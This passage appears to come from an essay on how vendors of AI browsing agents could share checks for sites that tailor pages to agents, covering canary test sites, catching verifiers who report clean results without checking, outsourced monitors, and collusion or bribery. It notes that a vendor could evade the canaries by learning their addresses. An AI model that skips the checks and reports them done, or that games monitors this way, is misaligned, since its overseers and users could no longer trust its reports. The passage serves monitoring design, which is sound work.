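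A pool tempts its members to report clean results without doing the checks. *It Takes Two* (2024) proves that in blockchains, shared ledgers whose participants verify one another's work, no scheme of rewards can make honest checking the most profitable choice when everyone else is honest. Every real check would then succeed, so a verifier can report success without looking and save the effort.

The pool could get round this by running test sites that deliberately tailor their pages, so that there is always something to find. It could use ordinary customer accounts to have each vendor's agent open those pages 10,000 times a month. A vendor that pairs 1 visit in 500 would expose about ten of those visits, so one that reported no exposures has almost certainly not been checking. The pool would have to change its test sites often, because a vendor that learned their addresses could check only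 those.

The vendors could instead pay a separate organisation to run the checks. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026) summarises earlier research on inspectors who can't commit to a policy. Handing the monitoring to someone with separate rewards can restore the commitment, but it creates room for collusion. An organisation paid for each verified check would have a reason to keep checking after months of finding nothing. But a large site would then have a single organisation to bribe, so the vendors should keep making a few checks of their own and compare the results.

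Pooling also makes a false accusation more harmful, because the shop could lose the customers of all five vendors instead of one. Each vendor should therefore examine the evidence itself before joining a ban, even if it trusts the pool enough to warn its users immediately.
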